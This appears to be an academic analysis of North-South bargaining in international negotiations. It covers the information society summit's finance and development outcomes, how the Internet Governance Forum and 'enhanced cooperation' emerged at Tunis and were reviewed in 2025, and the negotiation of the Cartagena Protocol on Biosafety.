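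Souter found that developing countries took a larger and more assertive part in the summit than they did in the ITU or the World Trade Organization. Rich countries often sent junior ministers or civil servants. But a few large developing countries gained most of the influence, by leading the challenge to American control of the internet. The smaller and poorest countries cared more about infrastructure finance, and Souter saw little sign that the summit had left them better able to argue for their interests in other forums. He warned against treating the gains of a few states as a gain for the developing world as a whole.

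The order of the negotiations probably made this worse. Negotiators closed the chapter on finance in February 2005 and then spent most of the remaining nine months on the internet. Rich countries badly wanted an acceptable outcome on the internet, so the G77 might have made agreement on it conditional on agreement on finance. But by then the poorest countries had already settled on finance, and linking the two issues would have required the larger developing countries to risk their own main goal to help the poorest.

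### What stayed off the agenda

In *Framing a Global Information Society Discourse* (March 2006), Gurumurthy and Parminder Jeet Singh put more of the blame on rich countries. They argued that governments of the North, led by the United States, had kept the most important economic questions out of the summit. When intellectual property came up, these governments said it belonged to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and they said telecommunications agreements belonged to the World Trade Organization. Developing countries had moved the patent dispute into bodies more favorable to them, and at the summit rich countries defended themselves by refusing to let another body take it up.

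Singh and Gurumurthy complained that the summit never discussed whether basic connectivity is a public good, something governments should pay for and make available to everyone. ICTs need a different kind of financing from ordinary goods and services if connectivity is a public good, but otherwise the donors were right to leave most of the work to companies. They called it "a huge failure" that the summit did not even establish a case for separate financing.

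The claim about intellectual property is convincing, because rich countries actively insisted on handling the subject in other venues. The claim about public finance needs qualifying. Peyer reports that Argentina, Brazil, Ghana, India, Senegal and several others won a sentence in the Tunis Agenda recognizing that public finance plays "a crucial role" in bringing ICTs to rural areas and disadvantaged people. Rich countries could accept this sentence because it placed the duty on each country's own budget, and they kept international public money out of the commitments. Singh and Gurumurthy themselves noted that governments in both North and South were still fighting over public provision at home, so Northern pressure is unlikely to be the only reason the summit avoided the question.

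Singh and Gurumurthy were more hopeful than Souter about the long term. They thought the summit made it legitimate to discuss the information society as a question of equity and social justice, whereas earlier reports had treated ICTs mainly as a matter of markets and efficiency. Souter struggled to see a lasting impact on anything except internet governance. He reported that many people in development agencies felt the development texts were already out of date when governments agreed them, and some of his interviewees suggested that the summit may even have slowed thinking down. The General Assembly has since reviewed the summit's results twice, in 2015 and in December 2025, which supports one part of Singh and Gurumurthy's argument, that the summit gave developing countries a lasting place to raise these questions. It is much less clear whether raising them there changed what anyone spent.

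### Judging the outcome

The development-first coalition easily won the mandate it wanted. Governments devoted the summit to development, and Russia's security proposals barely altered its course. The operative text also reads mostly as a development text, but Souter found few places where governments formally committed themselves to do anything, and more where they recognized, affirmed or encouraged something.

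The coalition did worse on powers. In September 2005 developing countries asked for strong international coordination to follow up the summit, possibly through a commission on the information society. According to Peyer, the United States wanted to remove even the words "mechanisms" and "follow-up". Governments left most of the question to the UN's Economic and Social Council and asked it to consider changing the work of its existing commission on science and technology. They also divided the Plan of Action among UN agencies under eleven headings, but few people attended the first meetings on these in May 2006. The only important new body, a forum on internet governance, came out of a different dispute.

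The Accra agreement was worth having, but the coalition lost on funding because the summit's texts placed no new financial obligation on any donor. Voluntary funding for digital development at the UN has stayed small since then. By the end of 2025, the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund had received about $8.6 million from donors, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026).

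Donors caused this defeat, not security-minded states. The donors accepted that poor countries lacked technology and that this mattered, but argued as development experts that a special fund was the wrong remedy. The African governments had won the argument that the summit should be about development, but this gave them no control over the donors' aid budgets.

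## Settling a dispute over control by creating a forum: Tunis and the Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the summit's most lasting new body, came out of a dispute over who should control the internet's address system. Governments failed to settle the dispute in Geneva in 2003 and again in Tunis in 2005. Instead, they agreed to create a forum where they could discuss the subject with companies and campaigners, and separately promised to cooperate better.

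Such a bargain is attractive when one side already holds what the other wants. The United States had authority over the address system and would keep it if the talks collapsed, so it could refuse any transfer of power. Its opponents could block the summit's final text, but that would not have transferred the authority. By agreeing to a forum, the United States gave up little, and its opponents got something to report at home and a place to press their case again.

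### Stability against equality

The domain name system translates names such as un.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every ending, such as .com or .br, and the servers that handle lookups for it. In 2005 a California nonprofit called ICANN administered the system, and the US Department of Commerce had to authorize each change to the root zone file. Other governments could only give advice, through ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee.

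American diplomats summarized the argument in a cable about the preparatory talks of September 2005, published as Scoop's *WSIS PrepCom III Meets in Geneva; Leaves Key Issues Unresolved* (2005). They had defended the US role as a contribution to the internet's long-term "stability and security", and credited the internet's success to people's freedom to innovate without interference. Security here meant a network that keeps working, and the United States used the word to argue against change. Russia had used it at the same summit to ask for new rules between states.

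The other side's main argument was sovereign equality. Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Saudi Arabia had long wanted governments to control the internet jointly, and several delegations objected to a single state having an essential role in running it. Another complaint concerned development, because internet providers in countries far from the main cables, many of them poor, had to pay the full cost of the international circuits that connected them. Some governments wanted a rule for sharing that cost, like the one for international telephone calls, but the United States said companies should negotiate the price.

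The complaints about authority and the cost of access needed different remedies. Putting an intergovernmental council in charge of the root zone file would not have made an internet connection in Bamako any cheaper. Combining the complaints helped the larger developing countries present a demand about authority as a demand on behalf of the poor, but it also meant that a concession on one could look like progress on both.

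### The Working Group on Internet Governance

At the Geneva summit, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a group to define internet governance and propose what to do about it. Its forty members came from governments, companies and civil society, and took part as individuals on an equal footing. They met four times between November 2004 and June 2005. IP-Watch reported that the United States stayed out to avoid having to agree to the group's conclusions.

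The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) put "unilateral control by the United States Government" first in its list of problems. It defined internet governance as the shared principles, rules and programs by which governments, companies and civil society shape the internet's use. That definition covered spam, crime and the cost of connections as well as domain names and IP addresses. Governments adopted it in Tunis and still use it.

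The members could not agree on how to replace American oversight, so they offered four models. In the first, a new council of governments would take over the Department of Commerce's functions, and ICANN would sit under it. The second had no oversight body, though governments might get a stronger advisory committee within ICANN. IP-Watch described the other two as more nuanced versions of the first. The group did agree that no single government should have "a pre-eminent role", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Internet governance four ideas no consensus*.

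It also agreed to recommend a forum, which it designed to fit all four models. Developing countries had no suitable place to discuss internet policy, because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development consisted mostly of rich countries, and bodies with a global membership either covered narrow subjects or admitted only governments. A government could support the forum without giving up its preferred answer on oversight, which is probably why the idea survived when the four models did not.

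The idea had opponents at first. In an account by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), the civil society network that commissioned Souter's study, APC's Willie Currie recalled that the United States, the private sector and the Internet Society, an association of engineers and users, had been against a forum "from Day One". They had some reason to be wary, since UN officials were saying that even a non-binding forum could become a basis for negotiations.

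### The EU changes position

The United States could count on European support until September 2005, when the EU proposed what it called a new cooperation model. The American cable described this as a plan to hand much of the internet's management to an intergovernmental body, and reported that Iran, Cuba, Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia promptly backed it. David Hendon, the British civil servant who spoke for the EU, wrote a personal account of the negotiations, *From oversight to enhanced cooperation*. It describes the proposal more mildly, as a public-private partnership that built on existing structures and had already moved a long way from oversight.

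Each description served the interests of those who gave it, and the EU's own members did not agree on what they wanted. Argentina, with support from Canada, Mexico, Singapore and others, then proposed improving existing institutions and adding a forum for public policy. The United States had preferred no new forum, but it showed interest in this plan. Because the EU seemed to be siding with critics of the United States, accepting a forum had become the smaller concession.

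### Three days in Tunis

The talks resumed on Sunday, 13 November, with heads of state due on Wednesday. WSIS's *Report of the Resumed Session of the Third Meeting* (2006) lists nine rival proposals for the disputed section, from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Iran, Japan, the African and Arab groups, and Russia with three other former Soviet states. Masood Khan, Pakistan's ambassador, chaired the talks, with about 500 people in the room.

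At lunchtime on Monday, Hendon told a meeting of EU delegates that he could see no way forward. As they were leaving, it occurred to him that governments might accept wording that no country owned and that each could interpret in its own way. He thought the demand for formal oversight could perhaps wait if the summit promised a real start to change.

Hendon asked a colleague, Martin Boyle, to draft half a page saying that governments should be able to influence internet matters that were properly their business, that the organizations running the internet should create ways for them to do so, and that a forum should bring companies and civil society into the debate. While dictating, Hendon came up with the term "enhanced cooperation". He could not remember anyone using it recently in the talks, so it did not favor anybody's earlier position.

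Boyle cleared the draft with the different camps inside the EU and took it to the American delegation, who said they could possibly agree. Hendon approached the countries opposing the United States through Raúl Echeberría of Uruguay, whom he knew from the working group. Echeberría spoke to the Brazilians, who were informal spokesmen for those countries, and they also said they could possibly agree. Because both sides had been consulted, neither would be alone in conceding something when the text became public.

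Khan had Hendon present the draft after the coffee break. The screen failed, so Hendon read the text aloud twice, telling delegates that nobody likes a good compromise. A drafting group then added so much that Khan compared the result to a Christmas tree on which everyone had hung a decoration. Khan produced his own version, closer to the EU's, and took delegates through repeated revisions on Tuesday.

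Two disputes remained that afternoon, according to APC. Russia wanted the ITU to run the forum's secretariat, while the United States wanted room for organizations such as the Internet Society. Delegates gave the job to the UN Secretary-General and left the ITU's role open. Saudi Arabia, Iran and China also wanted the Secretary-General to lead the enhanced cooperation process, while the United States and Australia wanted "relevant international organisations" to lead it. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General would start the process and those organizations would take part. Governments reached agreement at about ten that night, and Hendon remembers that Iran was the last to withdraw its objection.

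Hendon wrote from memory and no longer had a copy of his draft. Khan's official report thanked seven delegations for their help, including Singapore, Ghana and Uruguay, but not the British or the EU. Kieren McCarthy, who covered the summit for the technology news site *The Register*, named Singapore and Ghana as the leading brokers. But within days of the deal, APC called the result a variation on the EU's proposal, which supports Hendon's account of where the phrase came from. Others may well have done more to get it accepted.

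### Condoleezza Rice's letter

People often credit the outcome to a letter from the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, to her British counterpart, Jack Straw. Rice wrote shortly before the summit to complain about the EU's proposal. McCarthy reported from Tunis that the letter had "a big impact", and *The Register* later printed it under a headline calling it the letter that won the battle.

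Hendon denies this. He writes that the letter had no effect on the negotiators, and that no British minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him. On the night of the deal, however, he was more cautious. He told McCarthy that the British position was more or less set when the letter arrived, but that the letter might have influenced other EU members.

In his denial, he attributes the change in the EU's position to its own officials, but he means the change between the preparatory meetings of February and September 2005, before Rice wrote. By November, according to his own account, most EU members had come to prefer that commercial organizations keep running the internet, and he does not say why. American lobbying may have been part of the reason, as McCarthy thought, but large technology companies were also publicly defending the existing arrangements.

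The result can be explained without the letter, though the letter may have made some European governments act faster. APC observed that the United States would not negotiate on its oversight of ICANN at all. The summit worked by consensus and had run out of time, so any proposal to transfer authority needed American consent, and no one had much to offer in exchange. McCarthy himself wrote in the same article that only consensus was possible and that every radical proposal had failed.

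### What governments gave the forum

Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, reproduced in the Internet Governance Forum's *Overview of IGF*, gives the forum a wide mandate. The forum may discuss any public policy question about the internet, put different international bodies in touch with each other, and advise on making the internet available and affordable in developing countries. It may also identify new issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". The mandate includes "critical Internet resources", meaning names, addresses and the root system, so the critics who had failed to change American control of these resources won the right to discuss it in the forum.

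Under paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, as quoted in CircleID's *WSIS Deal*, the forum would have "no oversight function" and would not replace existing institutions. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide* argues that these limits were part of the design from the start and kept the forum open, because participants can speak more freely when they have no power to bind anyone. That is plausible, and the limits were also a condition of American consent.

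Enhanced cooperation, a separate promise, was supposed to let governments deal with international internet policy on an equal footing, without touching day-to-day technical operations. The forum had a convener and a host, since Greece had offered to hold the first meeting, but enhanced cooperation had only a start date. DW's *US Retains Control of Internet Traffic System* (2005) reported that the text set no target for an outcome. Hendon's phrase had worked because it had no agreed meaning, which also meant that nobody could later say what carrying it out would involve.

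Each side called the accord a success. The chief American negotiator, David Gross, told reporters that it had preserved the "unique role" of the United States and created no new international organization. The European Commission's *EU brokers deal on progressive internationalisation of Internet governance* (2005) described it as a further step toward shared control and said it was based largely on the EU's own proposals. A writer on the blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* thought the wording let everyone declare victory "even though nothing's changed".

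### From Athens to the end of American oversight

The first meeting took place in Athens in the autumn of 2006 under the title "Internet Governance for Development". ICANN's *WSIS and IGF* lists its four strands:

- openness, meaning free expression and the free flow of ideas;
- security, meaning trust and confidence through collaboration;
- diversity, meaning more languages and local content;
- access, meaning the policy and cost of connections.

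Capacity-building was part of all four strands. Development was in the meeting's title and much of its program, and "security" no longer referred to threats between states. None of the strands was about control of the root zone file. The organizers added critical internet resources as a main theme the following year, in Rio de Janeiro.

Some governments still wanted a body that could make decisions. In October 2011 India proposed to the General Assembly a Committee for Internet-Related Policies, with fifty member states that would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year. The committee would have developed international policy and overseen the organizations that run the internet, and companies, civil society and engineers would have sat in advisory groups. The Assembly did not create it. Some demands for rules also continued outside the forum. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, Russia and its allies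 tried to extend a telecommunications treaty to the internet.

Two working groups under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development then tried to agree on what enhanced cooperation required, but they ended in 2014 and 2018 without agreed recommendations. Their members had the same disagreement as the delegates in Tunis, and any definition would have shown which side had won in 2005.

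The General Assembly meanwhile renewed the forum for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. In 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its oversight of ICANN on condition that no intergovernmental body replaced it, and it did so in October 2016. Authority passed to ICANN's own community of companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments. In 2005 APC had thought the Tunis agreement would probably lead to a gradual shift in ICANN's oversight. Oversight did shift, but the states that had demanded the change did not benefit from it.

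### The twenty-year review

The summit's twenty-year review in 2025 reopened the two old disputes, over money and the role of governments, but not the question of whether the forum should exist. According to CADE's *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available*, the first full draft, in August, already envisaged a permanent mandate for the forum. Nobody challenged the idea in the final talks.

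Those talks began in New York on 9 December and nearly failed. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a commentary by a supporter of the forum, recounts that by the third day most of the draft's 127 paragraphs were in square brackets. The two ambassadors in charge, from Albania and Kenya, circulated a new version under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a state objects before a deadline. A handful of governments objected to a total of 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. A weekend revision also met opposition. The President of the General Assembly then put together a final version overnight, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 17 December as resolution 80/173.

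The table compares four successive texts to show what negotiators traded: the UN General Assembly's draft *Outcome document* of 7 November 2025, its drafts of 11 and 13 December, and the adopted resolution, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting*.

| Subject | 7 November | 11 December | 13 December | Adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum's status | Permanent, in a single line | Permanent, with a UN secretariat, staff and resources | Same | Same |
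| Governmental dialogue | None | "Considering" a segment for governments to talk with others | "Working on establishing" a segment for governments to talk with each other, open to all | A dialogue among governments in which all take part, but no "segment" |
| Forum's funding | Secretary-General to make proposals | A proposal mixing core UN money and voluntary gifts | A proposal for "sustainable funding" | Same |

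The governmental segment, in the second row, was the most contentious proposal. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* explains that some states wanted it as a way to carry out the old promise of enhanced cooperation, while others feared it would change the forum's character. The CircleID commentary says the segment's backers wanted a track that could negotiate recommendations. None of the drafts in the table gave a segment that power, so opponents feared what it might become. The draft of 13 December came closest to what the backers wanted, and the final version moved away from it.

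Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that G77 members wanted new financial mechanisms, the United States opposed them, and the EU preferred to make better use of existing ones. In the November draft, governments invited the Secretary-General to consider a task force that would include development banks and report in 2026. In the adopted text, they instead invite the ITU to set up an internal task force of UN agencies, "within existing resources", to report in 2027. The G77 had insisted on a task force, but this one lacks the independence that might have made it useful.

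The forum's supporters got a permanent forum, while the G77 got weaker versions of both its requests. The G77 had little to bargain with, because many of its members also wanted the forum to be permanent. Critics also lost a regular occasion to ask for changes, since the forum's mandate no longer expires. Speaking for the G77 after the adoption, Iraq regretted that negotiators had weakened the language on a governmental segment and complained that the last stage of negotiations had lacked transparency, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

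The forum did gain some money. The Secretariat told the Assembly that the new provisions would require about $1.4 million at first, including funding for six posts, if the UN had the money. This is a small sum for a global institution, but it gives the forum a claim on the UN's regular budget, while the development side of the summit still depends on voluntary funds and studies.

### Did the forum absorb the pressure for rules?

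Iran made the main criticism in its statement to the Assembly that day. It said that governments had promised each other an equal role in internet policy, and that the resolution treated the forum as a substitute for that promise, although the forum was meant to complement it. Enhanced cooperation therefore remained "undefined and unimplemented" after twenty years. On this view, a forum without powers helps whoever benefits from the existing arrangements, because others can complain there but nobody has to act on the complaints.

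The record supports part of this. Supporters of the forum could point to it whenever someone proposed an intergovernmental body, and in 2025 even the demand for a governmental role took the form of a session inside the forum. Those who opposed the forum in 2005 also came to like it. The Internet Society told the Assembly that it had long funded the forum, and when the United States threatened to call for a vote on the resolution, leading American technology organizations asked the State Department to keep supporting the forum. They would probably have been less enthusiastic about a body with authority over them.

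The forum more likely made the lack of rules easier to accept than caused it. The criticism assumes that there would have been rules without the forum, but the United States had refused to discuss its authority before the forum existed. The proposals of 2011 and 2012 went to other bodies and still did not bring the internet under intergovernmental control. The working groups on enhanced cooperation failed because their members disagreed, regardless of what was happening at the forum.

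The forum did keep opponents talking for twenty years when they might have stopped, and it spread the practice of including people from outside government. The General Assembly counts more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that now follow the forum's example. According to the CircleID commentary, references to stakeholders in the summit's texts rose from 22 in the Tunis Agenda (122 paragraphs) to 51 in the 2025 resolution (127 paragraphs).

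Governments have changed their language about participation more than their practice. They excluded everyone else from the final negotiations in December 2025, including the advisory board they had created to represent other stakeholders, whose members could not even observe silently. Governments seem to follow the norm of including other stakeholders during discussions, but not once they start negotiating a text.

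There is little evidence that the forum has changed decisions elsewhere. The clearest case concerns the forum itself, since participants at its 2025 meeting in Norway discussed the first outline of the resolution that made it permanent. Its yearly debates may have helped keep American oversight in question until 2016, but Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance were probably a stronger and more immediate cause. In resolution 80/173, governments asked the forum to report its results to other UN bodies and called on those bodies to take them into account, which suggests that they had not already been doing so.

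## Winning binding safety rules: the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety

Governments set up the Internet Governance Forum because they could not agree on rules. Almost six years earlier, in January 2000, they had agreed on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a set of binding rules to protect the environment and human health from genetically modified organisms. Under the protocol, a government can demand information about a modified seed before the first shipment arrives, and can refuse the seed even if nobody has proved that it does harm.

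Most developing countries led the demand for these rules. At the internet summit they talked mainly about access to a technology, but in the biosafety talks they put safety first. They did so because, as Falkner explains in *Regulating biotech trade* (2000), most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America lacked the scientists and regulators to judge modified organisms for themselves, and they hoped a treaty would bring legal backing, money and technical help.

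### From Article 19.3 to the Jakarta mandate

The demand arose during preparations for the Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments signed in 1992. In the opening chapter of Bail, Falkner and Marquard's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2002), Falkner writes that several developing countries feared becoming a testing ground for unsafe products. The European Community supported them in principle. The United States, backed by Japan, replied that biotechnology needed no special rules and that such rules would interfere with trade. It had a fast-growing industry to protect: American biotechnology revenue rose 28 percent to $8.1 billion between 1991 and 1992, according to Munson (1995), in *Should a biosafety protocol be negotiated as part of the Biodiversity Convention?*

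The two sides compromised on Article 19.3 of the convention, in which governments promised only to consider "the need for and modalities of" a protocol. But this put the question before a body in which developing countries had a majority and the United States, which never ratified the convention, had no vote.

The United States did get some of the wording it wanted. International rules on hazardous waste and dangerous chemicals, some of them voluntary, already used the term "prior informed consent" for the principle that an exporter should ask the importing country first. Gupta (2001), in *Advance Informed Agreement*, reports that American negotiators insisted on "advance informed agreement" so that modified organisms would not sound like toxic waste. They also insisted on "living modified organism" instead of "genetically modified organism", to draw attention away from genetics. The new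 terms changed little of substance, because the procedure still gave the importing country a veto.

The convention's members adopted a negotiating mandate in Jakarta in November 1995. Developing countries got the broad subject they wanted, the "safe transfer, handling and use" of modified organisms. Richer countries got wording that focused the protocol on movement across borders, which kept it mostly out of their domestic farming and research. Negotiators also had to take into account the precautionary principle, which roughly means that a government may act against a possible danger before science has confirmed it.

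Government experts had met in Madrid that July to list what a protocol might contain. They all supported risk assessment, advance informed agreement and capacity-building, but only some supported provisions on liability, finance and socio-economic effects. The finished treaty's provisions on those last three subjects are its weakest.

### Five coalitions and a change of subject

A working group met six times between 1996 and 1999 under Veit Koester, a Danish official. At the first three meetings, he discouraged delegates from bargaining and had them list topics and define terms.

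Meanwhile, the area planted with modified crops grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, according to figures Falkner cites. Modified soybeans and maize entered the ordinary grain trade, so a treaty that most delegates had expected to govern seeds and experimental organisms might now cover shiploads of food. The law journal article *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000) points out that trade and agriculture officials therefore had to join environmental officials in the talks. Five coalitions had formed by the end of the sixth meeting.

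| Group | Members | Main demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like-Minded Group | Most developing countries, including China | Cover every modified organism and products made from them; let importers weigh social and economic effects |
| European Union | Its member states | Let importers act on precaution; do not put the treaty below trade law |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Countries of the region outside the EU | Apply advance agreement to all modified organisms |
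| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland | Rely on risk assessment, but never treat an importer's silence as consent |
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, United States, Uruguay | Base decisions on sound science and trade law; exempt commodity crops |

The Like-Minded Group was the G77 without Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. These three countries exported crops and had left to join the Miami Group, according to Third World Network, an organization that campaigned for a strong treaty. Their departure split the G77 but probably made the remaining countries' position firmer, because most of them expected to import modified crops and few expected to sell them. Miami Group members grew almost all of the world's modified crops. In 1998 the United States had 74 percent of the total area, Argentina 15 percent and Canada 10 percent.

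The Miami Group presented the matter as a trade issue. It feared that governments would use vague environmental rules to protect their farmers from competition. One American delegate told Gupta that the best-known international statement of precaution was "so wide-open that you can drive a truck through it".

Supporters of biotechnology also argued that it could aid development. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999), a report from an independent service covering UN environmental talks, lists Jimmy Carter and Nelson Mandela among prominent people who had stressed that the technology could help feed growing populations. Most of the governments that were supposed to benefit did not negotiate on this basis. They worried that modified crops would make their farmers dependent on foreign seed companies and displace traditional livelihoods.

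Gupta (1999), in *Framing 'Biosafety' in an International Context*, concluded that the two sides had no common idea of what biosafety meant, because they wanted the treaty for incompatible purposes. Exporters wanted science to be the only test, so that a company could predict whether a country would accept its maize. Importers wanted governments to be free to reach different decisions from the same evidence, since one country might have wild relatives of maize to protect, or citizens who will accept less risk. Better evidence would not settle this disagreement, because it was partly about how much risk is acceptable and who should decide.

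### Collapse at Cartagena

Delegates from 138 governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to finish the treaty, with thirty articles of the draft still unresolved. Four days into the meeting, Koester, the chair, issued his own text to force a choice. The working group passed it on for adoption, but more than fifty countries recorded reservations. Some called it a "biotrade" protocol, and Mauritius complained that Koester had thrust it down delegates' throats.

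Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister, then took over and gathered ten spokespersons for the main groups. On the last night the EU offered a package that would have deleted a clause protecting existing trade obligations and let the treaty's members decide later how advance agreement should apply to commodity crops. In return, the EU would drop the operative paragraph that let importers refuse an organism without full scientific certainty. Every group except the Miami Group accepted the package, with one amendment, and the talks broke up before dawn on 24 February.

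Canada, speaking for the Miami Group, objected to particular articles and proposed that the talks resume. Egziabher, the Like-Minded Group's chief negotiator, therefore overstated the Miami Group's position when he wrote in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations* that it wanted no regulation at all. But Falkner describes the American position as "no deal is better than a bad one", and because decisions required consensus, a few exporters could block a deal over everyone else's objections.

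### What changed before Montreal

European consumers had turned against modified food. Regulators there stopped approving new modified crops in 1998 and then made labels compulsory, and North American exports fell sharply. Much of this happened before the Cartagena meeting, although it is often given as the reason the exporters gave way. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin already reported in February 1999 that French farmers had destroyed modified maize and that Prince Charles had vowed not to eat such food.

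The alarm more likely worked by changing what each side could accept. In Cartagena the EU had offered to give up the operative clause on precaution, but in Montreal a year later it insisted on one. Exporters were losing sales without a treaty, which made failing to agree less attractive to them. Some businesses welcomed the final text because they hoped common rules would make the trade respectable.

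The exporters also failed to move the subject to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Before the WTO met in Seattle in late 1999, Canada and Japan proposed a WTO working group on biotechnology, and the United States wanted new trade rules for modified products. Developing countries objected. When the EU's trade commissioner agreed to a working group anyway, EU governments rebuked him. The Seattle meeting collapsed, and the proposals failed with it. Supporters of a strong protocol had seen how easily the WTO might take over the issue, which gave them a reason to settle quickly.

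Mayr also changed the negotiating format. In Vienna in September 1999, he seated two spokespersons from each coalition at a round table and had the other delegates work through them. The spokespersons drew colored balls from a bag to set the speaking order. Every coalition could now watch the bargaining, which answered the complaint that a text had appeared from nowhere. Mayr could also see which disagreements were deepest, and he left trade law until the groups had made progress on commodity crops.

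Delegates gave Mayr much of the credit, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000), though people tend to praise the chair after a success. The seating plan may have helped prevent confusion or resentment from causing another failure once an agreement had become possible, but it cannot explain why the Miami Group accepted terms it disliked.

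The negotiations still nearly failed. On the day before the final session in Montreal, the Miami Group announced that it wanted to reopen articles already agreed, and every other group refused. By Friday evening, 28 January 2000, negotiators had settled the famous disputes over precaution and trade law, but they then spent most of the night on shipping documents. SUNS (2000), a development news bulletin, reports that Egziabher gathered the Like-Minded Group to explain that the Miami Group opposed requiring exporters to identify genetically modified commodities.

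Some delegates were surprised that paperwork was the last issue to be settled. Others pointed out that each side could interpret the wording on precaution in its own way, whereas exporters would have to pay for documents at once. Under the compromise, papers for commodity shipments would state that the shipments "may contain" modified organisms, with details to follow within two years. Governments adopted the protocol at 4:50 on Saturday morning.

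### One variety of maize, three shipments

The treaty's effect depends on what a shipment is for. Suppose a company in one member country wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in another, which has never imported that variety.

Because farmers will plant the seed, the advance informed agreement procedure applies. The exporting government must send the importing government written notice, or make the company do so, with a description of the modification, earlier risk assessments and instructions for safe handling. If the notice arrives on 1 March, the importing government has 90 days, until 30 May, to acknowledge it, and 270 days, until 26 November, to decide. It may approve the seed, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. It can also make the exporter carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. Unless it approves without conditions, it must give reasons.

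The importing government's silence does not count as consent. The procedure covers only the first shipment of a variety for planting, but the government may change its decision later if new scientific information appears, and the exporter can request a review.

Suppose the company sends 30,000 tonnes of the same maize to be milled into flour. Nobody has to ask permission through the treaty's main procedure, but a member government that approves the maize for its own market must report the approval to the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database. The importing government can then refuse the grain under its own law. A developing country with no such law can announce through the database that it will decide on first imports after a risk assessment.

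This lighter procedure was the exporters' largest gain. Falkner notes that commodities made up the vast majority of trade in modified organisms. The Miami Group argued that advance agreement would force farmers, silo operators and shippers to keep modified and ordinary crops apart at great expense, and that grain for eating posed no serious threat to the environment. But a maize kernel sold as food can still grow, and a farmer who buys it at a market may plant it. The lighter procedure therefore leaves a gap in the safety rules for countries where farmers often save or buy grain for seed.

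If the company mills the maize first and ships flour, the shipment contains no living organism and almost none of the protocol applies. Developing countries wanted the protocol to cover such products, arguing that their effects were uncertain, but they lost. They also lost on medicines, because the protocol exempts human pharmaceuticals that other international agreements or organizations address.

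### Precaution as a legal rule

When negotiators wrote these rules, there was no clear case of a modified organism damaging the environment, and scientists disagreed about how likely such damage was. Because the harm might never occur, the central legal question was how much uncertainty an importing country could act on.

The protocol places fewer limits on precautionary measures than two earlier texts do. The WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets a government restrict imports when evidence is insufficient, but only provisionally. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration covers graver threats than the protocol does and calls for cost-effective measures. The protocol's clauses, Article 10.6 for organisms that will enter the environment and Article 11.8 for commodities, don't require measures to be provisional or cost-effective.

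| Text | When it applies | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Measures should be cost-effective |
| WTO agreement, Article 5.7 | Scientific evidence is insufficient | The government must seek more evidence and review the measure |
| Protocol, Articles 10.6 and 11.8 | The extent of possible harm is uncertain | The decision must be "appropriate" and aim to avoid or reduce the harm |

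Negotiators removed proposed wording that would have required importers to review precautionary decisions as evidence improved. The EU and developing countries hailed the result as the first operative precaution clause in a global environmental treaty. The Miami Group said the clause gave importers nothing they did not already have under WTO rules.

Gupta thinks the text supports both readings. Elsewhere the treaty requires a "scientifically sound" risk assessment, which favors the exporters' view, but scientists disagree about what is sound. Regulators in many rich countries, for example, compare a modified food with its conventional counterpart, a test that critics have called pseudo-scientific. On her account, the exporters did not get the predictability they wanted, and the importers got flexibility without an agreed principle. She had earlier concluded that the two sides had no shared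 understanding of biosafety, but they could still agree on the wording of a treaty, much as governments later agreed on "enhanced cooperation" in Tunis.

The ambiguity probably helps importers more than exporters. A government that refuses a shipment keeps it out during any legal dispute, which the exporter has to start. A small country that depends on the exporter for trade or aid may still hesitate to use the clause.

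Negotiators dealt with trade law in the same way. Most delegates thought an earlier draft put the protocol below the WTO, because it would have preserved existing trade obligations except where they threatened serious damage to biodiversity. Mayr proposed giving the protocol and trade agreements equal status, but the Miami Group feared this would let governments escape their trade commitments. The final preamble satisfied one side by stating that the protocol does not change rights and obligations under existing agreements, and the other by adding that this statement does not subordinate the protocol to them.

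In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about the EU's freeze on approvals, and in 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions. The panel did not apply the protocol, because the protocol did not bind all WTO members and the three complainants had not joined it. The panel therefore did not test the preamble's two sentences. The case showed that a state outside a safety treaty can sometimes contest the treaty's effects in another forum.

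### What developing countries did not get

Article 26 lets a government consider socio-economic effects when it decides on imports, but only those that arise from an organism's impact on biodiversity, and only in a way consistent with its other international obligations. A government could cite the loss of local maize varieties on which indigenous communities depend. Article 26 gives little support to an objection based merely on farmers having to buy patented seed every year. The Like-Minded Group had wanted the treaty to cover economic dependence of this kind, but most rich countries replied that it belonged in national policy.

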